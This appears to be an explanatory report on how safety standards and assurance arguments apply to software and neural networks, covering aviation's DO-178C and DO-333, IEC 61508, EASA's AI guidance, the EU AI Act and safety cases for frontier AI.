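The idea came from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main channel had about 100,000 lines of code and a target of at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The backup was much simpler and used no software. If assessors put the chance of a design fault in the backup at 1%, the bound on the chance that both fail on a given demand would be 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. This multiplication would not be justified if they knew only that the backup fails once in 100 demands.

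In practice nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and the uncertainties can be correlated. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the engineers understood the requirements, in which case pA = 10⁻⁴ and pB = 10⁻³. If they did not, pA = 10⁻² and pB = 10⁻¹. Multiplying the average values of pA and pB gives about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, but the correct figure, the average of the products, is 10⁻⁴, over eight times as much. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, assessors can still get a cautious bound from three estimates.

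In the car with a verified braking program, the neural network is A and the braking program is B. A proof helps make pB small, but B's specification must also describe the danger correctly. The multiplication assumes that demands arrive at random. If an attacker can always find a demand on which the network fails, pA is 1 and the bound is pB.

The two channels should also share as little as possible. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which software did not properly filter out false spikes in sensor data. That software had no independent backup. A verified brake controller that receives the same false readings as the neural network may do nothing when it should brake. A backup can also cause harm by acting when it should not, so its false alarms need a separate analysis.

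### Where a proof fits in a safety case

A safety case records how the evidence supports the claim and what could undermine it. Many safety cases build on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work. *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014) describes his scheme, which links data to a claim through a warrant, the reason the data support the claim. The scheme also records how certain the claim is and what could rebut it.

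Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use a more detailed structure. The table applies it to the language model whose messages pass through a small verified filter. The percentages are illustrative, and each is conditional on the earlier subclaims being true.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The model cannot send messages to unapproved addresses. |
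| Subclaims | The filter sends messages only to addresses on the list (99%). Every message goes through the filter (95%). The list contains only addresses the company approved (90%). |
| Argument | If all three subclaims are true, no message can reach an unapproved address. |
| Sideclaim, a condition for the argument to work | The addresses on the list cannot forward messages elsewhere. |
| Evidence | A checked proof about the filter, an inspection of the network, an audit of the list |
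| Defeater, a recorded reason for doubt | A maintenance port may let messages bypass the filter. |
| Residual concern, a doubt judged small enough to accept | A rare hardware fault could change an address after the check. |

The verification result is evidence for only one subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what a piece of evidence is from what it means for the system. Here the evidence is that a checker accepted a certificate for a particular file. To conclude that the installed filter obeys the rule, the company must also show that the file matches the installed program and that the formula captures the rule.

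Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to resolve the defeaters and check the logic before they calculate confidence. If the port exists, the company should close it rather than subtract a few percentage points from its confidence. Once the logic holds, confidence in all three subclaims is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 85%, before allowing for doubt about the sideclaim. Making the proof certain would raise this by less than one percentage point, while improving the audit until confidence in the list reached 99% would raise it to 93%.

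Subclaims that support the same point in different ways need a different calculation. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automated analysis gives 90%. If the methods are independent, the combined doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%. But if assessors are only 90% confident that the methods are diverse enough, the formula lowers overall confidence to 89.5%, less than testing alone. This is too pessimistic if the only concern is that the methods overlap, because testing would still give 95% even if the analysis added nothing.

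### Monitoring the assumptions

An assumption that was true when engineers wrote the safety case can become false later. For example, Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for HorizontalCAS assumes that the other aircraft never turns. An operator could record every encounter in which the other aircraft turns and treat each one as a defeater, even if nothing went wrong.

Monitoring reduces the risk only if someone acts on it in time. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an earlier study of a safety case for advanced AI, which claimed that a dangerous function would be out of service within a week. The study's estimates were 48% that monitoring would detect every new kind of cyberattack within a day, 81% that staff would then revise the safety case within five days, and 56% that they would take the system offline within another day. All three steps have to succeed, and each figure assumes that the earlier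 steps did, so the overall confidence is

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 ≈ 22%.

These figures are judgements, not measurements, but they show how little protection a monitoring plan may give. Suppose a system would otherwise stay in service for a year after an assumption failed. A 22% chance of removing it within a week would cut the average exposure from 365 days to about 286, while a 95% chance would cut it to about 25. Like staged deployment, monitoring doesn't help much if the first failure is catastrophic.

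Using the system without failures is also evidence about the argument. In the engineer's example, there was one chance in 1,000 of a flaw that would cause a failure once in 100 uses. A system with such a flaw has only about a 5% chance of working 300 times in a row, so after 300 uses without a failure, the chance that the flaw exists falls to about 1 in 20,000. A flaw that causes a failure once in a million uses would remain almost as likely as before.

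### Are the probabilities only guesses?

Nobody has measured how often arguments about AI systems turn out to be flawed, so all these probabilities depend heavily on judgement. A precise number can hide this. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where managers relied on low numerical estimates of risk although engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. Verbal estimates can also mislead, as when officials disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961.

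Methods for combining the numbers can also give implausible results, as Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway found when they examined 12 of them. In one example, they reduced confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, but confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would multiply by the 0.01% and that assessors should reject such an argument before calculating anything. This answers the example but doesn't improve the initial estimates.

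The best reply is that anyone deciding whether to use a system already judges these probabilities, even without writing them down. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the *Challenger* decision, argues that rough expert estimates are unavoidable when doing nothing is also a choice.

Rough estimates can still show where more work would help most. In the engineer's example, the possible flaw contributes 10⁻⁵ to the probability of failure and the calculated risk contributes 10⁻⁹. Even if her estimate for the flaw were 1,000 times too high, the flaw would still contribute ten times as much as the calculated risk. She should therefore spend the next month checking the specification and the assumptions rather than reducing the calculated risk. But she could not use the same estimate to promise a regulator that the system fails only once in 100,000 uses, because if it were 1,000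 times too low, the system would fail once in every 100.

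## Setting the standard for a high-stakes system

An engineer who cannot give a regulator a reliable failure rate can still show that she did what a standard requires. For most safety standards, the writers first decide how bad each kind of failure would be and how often it would be tolerable, then choose the evidence a developer must supply. Civil aviation has worked this way for half a century, and its regulators are now trying to extend the approach to neural networks.

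### Where one in a billion comes from

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per 10⁹ flight hours grew out of the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The derivation appears in *System Design and Analysis*, guidance from the Joint Aviation Authorities, which used to coordinate Europe's aviation regulators.

1. Aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes.
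2. Problems with the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of these, or one per ten million hours.
3. New designs should do no worse, so all system failures together may cause at most 10⁻⁷ serious accidents per hour.
4. Nobody can check that total until someone has analysed every system on the aircraft. The JAA therefore assumed that 100 different failure conditions could each prevent a safe landing, and gave each an equal share.

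The limit for one failure condition is therefore 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The JAA concedes that the figure of 100 is arbitrary. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause a serious accident every million hours, ten times the intended total rate.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has kept the Concorde values. It explains in *System Design and Analysis* (2024) that aircraft designed this way have remained acceptably safe in service. But with narrow exceptions, the FAA rejects any design in which a single failure can be catastrophic, no matter how unlikely that failure is. It also rejects a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ if experience shows that the failure can happen.

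Engineers can calculate such figures for hardware because they can measure how often parts fail. Suppose an aircraft is lost only if two independent sensors both fail, and each fails once in 100,000 hours on average. On a one-hour flight, the chance of losing both is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit. But suppose the second sensor can fail without anyone noticing, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. Just before a check, the chance that it is broken is about 10⁻², so the chance of losing both is about 10⁻⁷. Checking it every 10 hours lowers this to about 10⁻⁹. A verified backup controller needs the same calculation, because a proof about its program does not show that its processor still works.

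The calculation does not work for software. Two computers running the same faulty program produce the same error at the same moment, so engineers cannot multiply their failure rates. The JAA considered it infeasible to assess how many errors remain in a program after development, and no practical test can demonstrate a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹. The FAA takes a similar view of pilot errors. Aviation safety assessments therefore include no failure probability for software errors or pilot errors.

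### Rigour in place of a failure rate

For aviation software, the severity of a failure determines how much work the developer has to do. The standard is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued in 2011. It has five levels, each with a list of objectives that the developer must meet and document. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, counts 71 objectives in all, 43 of them about verification.

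| Severity | Worst effect on people | Allowed probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
| Minor | Some discomfort | about 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 |
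| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no limit | E | 0 |

The third column applies to failures that engineers can treat statistically, and the last two apply to software. DO-178C provides no way to convert between them. A developer who meets all 71 objectives has not shown that the program fails less than once in 10⁹ hours, but regulators accept that amount of work as enough for a function whose failure would be catastrophic.

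Some objectives concern how thoroughly the tests exercise the program. Suppose a program lets the engines reverse their thrust if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must also show that each condition can change the result by itself. Three tests show this here, one with both conditions true, one with only the wheels on the ground, and one with only the lever pulled. With n conditions, the tester needs at least n + 1 tests, which is far fewer than the 2ⁿ combinations when n is large.

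These measures provide almost no information about how a neural network behaves. The code that runs an ACAS Xu network is a short loop, and its only decision is whether a sum is positive. A handful of tests will run every statement and produce both outcomes of that decision, which satisfies the requirement at Level A without showing how the network's 13,000 weights work together. DO-178C also requires developers to trace each piece of code to a requirement, but nobody can do this for an individual weight.

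### What a proof can replace

DO-333, a supplement to the DO-178C standard, lets developers use formal verification instead of some tests. Under the previous version of the standard, they could propose a proof only as an alternative method and had to persuade the authorities to accept it. Airbus did this for the A380 airliner, though apparently not easily, according to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011). Joyce belonged to the group that drafted the supplement.

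A proof can replace the tests that check whether a program meets its requirements on normal and abnormal inputs. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes how Airbus does this with "unit proof" on parts of the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. An engineer writes a precondition and a postcondition for each small function before it is coded in C. A tool then tries to prove that the code satisfies them.

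Replacing tests creates a difficulty, because test coverage also helps to reveal missing requirements and code that has no business being there. DO-333 therefore asks for four other things:

1. Every requirement has a proof, and someone has justified every assumption behind it, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
2. The requirements specify an output for every input condition, and an input condition for every output.
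3. The outputs depend only on the inputs that the design says they should depend on.
4. Reviewers have looked for code that matches no requirement. They cannot leave this to a proof tool, because any practical tool would miss some of it.

These steps don't guarantee that the requirements are complete. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement.

The developer must also show that the method is sound and, where necessary, have the tool approved. If the proof is about the source code, the developer must show that the property still holds for the compiled program. Airbus does this by analysing the compiler's output.

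DO-333 accepts a proof that uses a simplified model only if the model is conservative (an over-approximation), meaning that whatever is true of the model is also true of the real program. In an example based on Joyce's, either input x or input y switches the power on, and input z switches it off. An engineer simplifies the model by leaving out y. The model now implies that after z the power stays off until the next x, which is false. A conservative model would allow the power to come on at any time after z. Engineers couldn't use it to prove that the power stays off, but they also couldn't use it to prove anything false about the program.

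Joyce stresses that some testing is always necessary. Airbus still tests how the parts work together on the real hardware, including their timing, as well as the broader requirements written only in ordinary language. The drafting group also concluded that developers could not yet mix proof and testing to establish coverage of a single component. A team that proves most of a component and tests the rest may therefore have to do nearly all the usual coverage tests. When a team applies formal methods to the compiled program itself, an extra objective covers how it used them, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020).

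Proof can still save more effort than it takes. Moy and Ledinot report that aviation projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development, and that unit proof took Airbus less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it makes maintenance easier. Dassault engineers used proof experimentally on flight-control software for business jets. One tool proved about 85% of a few hundred conditions that the software relies on, and a second tool proved the rest. Engineers had justified these conditions by hand before, so Dassault could not measure a saving in tests.

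DO-178C and DO-333 require people to review the requirements, justify the method and trace the code to its purpose, but not to understand a proof. An aviation authority can accept a proof that nobody has read because people can still explain what each part of the program is for. People can't explain the parts of a neural network this way, so someone who applies DO-333's rules to one loses that safeguard.

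### Factories, reactors and secure computers

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, such as those that shut down a chemical plant. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how often a safety function may fail dangerously. The table shows the levels for functions in continuous use and the standard's advice on using formal proof to verify software.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Formal proof |
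|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | No recommendation |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Recommended |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Recommended |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Highly recommended |

A developer may omit a "highly recommended" technique but has to explain why, so even SIL 4 does not strictly require a proof. Joyce quotes one complaint from aviation engineers, made before DO-333 existed, that European standards such as IEC 61508 accepted formal proofs while aviation had no objective way to assess them.

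IEC 61508 gives software a safety integrity level (SIL) with a numerical failure target, but the evidence that software meets the target is a list of techniques. No experiment has shown that teams using the SIL 4 techniques produce software that fails ten times less often than teams using those for SIL 3. For systems that act only on demand, SIL 4 means failing less than once in 10,000 demands. The British nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite would not allow that claim for safety-critical software. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

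Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of computer products, has seven evaluation assurance levels. The highest, EAL7, requires formal methods. The developer must state the security policy, the product's interface and its overall design mathematically, and prove that they agree. Evaluators also test the product and try to break into it. EAL7 doesn't require a proof that the code itself is correct, so the proof of the seL4 microkernel goes further in that respect.

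EAL7 also requires the product's internal structure to be as simple as possible, so evaluators can understand the design as well as check the proofs. Few products qualify. One is a data diode from the Dutch company Fox-IT, a device that lets information pass in only one direction.

A Common Criteria evaluation assurance level (EAL) describes how closely evaluators examined a product, not what the product protects against. Windows 2000 received EAL4 in 2002 for a set of requirements that assumed its users were well managed and not hostile, so buyers could not take the rating as evidence of protection from determined attackers.

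### Neural networks in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than other regulators in describing what it expects of neural networks. The second issue of its concept paper, from 2024, covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2). It leaves more autonomous systems for later. EASA describes the paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance.

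The paper replaces the assurance of ordinary software with "learning assurance", which covers the training data, the training process and the finished network. Formal verification can provide some of the evidence for this. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) note that EASA's first concept paper already advocated formal methods for checking the learning process and the trained network.

EASA and Collins Aerospace tested formal methods on a Collins network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a summary of their 2023 report, concludes that formal methods can provide evidence for several certification objectives. They can show that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the estimate, that the network handles unusual inputs, and that it behaves as intended, which in one case meant monotonically.

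The demonstration was modest. Ground crews use the network's estimates to plan maintenance, so the network does not control an aircraft in flight. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023), a paper on the same kind of network, reduces each general property to a representative set of smaller ones to make the calculation manageable. EASA also found that the tools need to scale better before developers can apply them to networks with many inputs. A follow-up project took on three harder cases, which EASA lists as the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, speech recognition for air traffic control, and visual inspection of aircraft.

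To address unexplained results, EASA asks for explanation as well as verification. Its concept paper distinguishes explanations that help developers and accident investigators find out why the network behaved as it did from those that help users in their work. A proof cannot provide the second kind. A pilot who receives an unexpected advisory has to decide within seconds whether to follow it, and a certificate with 100,000 cases is no help. The objectives vary with the application, so a maintenance tool need not meet the same demands as a landing system.

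EASA has begun to turn the concept paper into regulation. It published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the proposal keeps explainability alongside technical robustness and human oversight. The amount of assurance required depends on both the AI's authority and its effect on safety. A second proposal will connect these general rules to the existing law for each part of aviation.

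An industry standard should eventually supply the details. A joint committee of EUROCAE and the engineering association SAE International has worked on it since 2019, under the names ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee had planned to publish at the end of 2025, but when it invited comments on a draft that summer, it was aiming for June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* shows that the committee has discussed the use of formal methods, but applicants cannot rely on the standard's rules for proof or explanation until the text is final.

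In the United States, the FAA has preferred to learn from individual applications before writing general rules. NASA (2024) listed the evidence that developers should gather about machine-learned components, but did not specify how much is enough for a component of a given importance. For ordinary software, the table of levels and objectives sets that amount by convention. There is no agreed equivalent for neural networks yet.

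ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It describes how to state and check several kinds of property, including whether an output stays stable when the input changes and which outputs the network can reach. It also covers how much each input contributes to the result, which may help people interpret the network. The standard is useful to an engineer who has already decided what to prove. But it sets no pass mark, so a regulator can't use it to determine how much robustness a car or an aircraft needs, and it doesn't require the developer to explain why the network is robust.

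### General-purpose and frontier AI

Outside aviation, the EU's AI Act has the broadest rules. High-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must state their systems' accuracy. The Act sets no maximum failure rate and does not require formal proof. Providers can support their claims with tests, documentation and records of use.

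European standards committees are writing harmonised standards to make these duties more precise. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding duty. The standards were late, and in July 2026 an amending law postponed the duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. Aircraft are regulated separately, and EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

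The AI Act requires that users of a high-risk system be able to interpret its output, and it lets people affected by certain decisions ask what role the system played. A bank that had proved its loan-scoring network monotonic in income would still owe a rejected applicant an explanation. The proof might help, because the bank could then truthfully say that a higher income could not have lowered the score.

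Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce serious risks. The Act does not require proof from them either. A legal duty to prove a chatbot harmless would be impossible to meet, because verifiers cannot handle models of that size and nobody can define harmlessness formally.

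Audit laws such as Illinois's SB 315 rely on an outside auditor, who can use records, interviews and test results to compare a developer's conduct with the law and with the developer's own promises. This catches a company that skips its own safety tests, but may not help if the tests were too weak. Auditing does not depend on formal proof, though proof certificates would suit it well, since an auditor could recheck the certificate for a message filter, for example.

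In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that safety cases should come before frontier training runs. At that point a verifier cannot check the network, because its final weights don't exist yet. A developer could still prove properties of the software that will contain the model, such as a rule that no process in the training environment can open a connection to the internet. The rest of the case would have to rely on evidence from earlier models, tests planned for stages of the training, and a commitment to stop if results are bad. The safety case matters most when the new model can do something its predecessors could not, but that is also when evidence from earlier models is weakest.

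None of these rules fixes a tolerable frequency for the worst outcomes, so they leave out the middle step of aviation's method. An airliner that carries 200 people and crashes once in 10⁹ hours causes an average of 2 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. If society allowed an AI system the same average, a failure that killed a million people could happen only once in 5 × 10¹² hours, or about 570 million years. No test or safety argument could show that a system fails so rarely, which explains why the rules don't set a frequency. A regulator could still limit what a system is able to do, and a developer has some chance of showing that the system meets those limits.

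### Who writes the rules

Companies that have to meet aviation standards also help write them. Joyce lists 25 people in the group that drafted DO-333, two of them from the FAA and EASA. Most of the others came from aircraft makers, their suppliers, research bodies and firms that sell verification tools. Moy, Ledinot and three co-authors wrote a favourable account of proof under the new rules. Three of the five had served in that group, and Moy works for AdaCore, which sells proof tools.

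The work on neural networks follows the same pattern. EUROCAE lists employees of Airbus and Thales as chairs of its working group for ED-324, and an employee of Collins as secretary. Collins Aerospace (2023) said that one aim of its project with EASA was to position itself as a technology leader. EASA published a presentation from the follow-up project that describes Numalis, which sells formal analysis of AI, as the editor of an ISO/IEC standard on robustness.

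These people have an interest in rules that their own products can satisfy. But they also know more than anyone else about what the tools can do, and a standard written without them might include impossible requirements or fail to cover a well-known weakness. The more important safeguard is that someone else decides whether to accept the result. The FAA recognises DO-178C as one acceptable way to show compliance, and can ask for more evidence if it thinks the method has fallen short.

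That separation is much weaker for frontier AI, where a developer can choose which dangerous capabilities to test for, set the thresholds, run the tests and interpret the results. A mandatory safety case would improve on this only if somebody outside the company had the expertise and authority to reject it. The same applies to the proposal from OpenAI, which would itself have to prepare such cases.

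### Certifying the process

Critics often say that software standards certify a process because nobody can measure the outcome. The developer shows that engineers held reviews and ran the required tests, and the regulator infers that the product is safe. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, makes a version of this argument, holding that a good process is necessary but not sufficient and that developers should state explicit claims about the product and supply evidence for each.

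The usual reply is that the process has worked. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that nobody had attributed a death to faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B appeared in 1992. If aircraft with such software had flown 500 million hours since then, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour on the rate of fatal implementation errors, for all the software on an aircraft combined. No developer could have shown this by testing before release. However, backup systems, trained pilots and cautious designers also prevent deaths, and the record doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to the standard.

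That claim covers only errors in carrying out the requirements. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The software largely did what its requirements specified. Boeing had rated the hazard as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly, so the design did not receive the scrutiny that the top category demands. Because the level of evidence depends on the severity rating, a mistake in that rating weakens every later step, including any proof. After the crashes, Congress passed a law calling for clearer documentation of failure modes and pilot response times, and the FAA's 2024 guidance reflects that law.

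Formal verification partly answers the criticism, because a checked certificate is evidence about the product itself. The certificate is just as good if a careless team produced it, provided the property is right and the certificate applies to the installed system. Establishing those two conditions still requires reviews, traceability and independent inspection. DO-333 sensibly accepts the proof as a verification result and uses process requirements for what the proof cannot cover.

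AI developers cannot cite aviation's record to defend their own processes. Airworthiness authorities have used essentially the same severity categories since Concorde, and DO-178B remained in force for about 19 years, long enough for failures to accumulate and be traced to their causes. AI developers replace their models, and often their testing methods, within months. To learn whether an AI safety process works, regulators will need every developer to report failures and near misses, along with the assurance each system had received. Until regulators have those reports, compliance with a process mainly shows that the developer took the care experts currently recommend.
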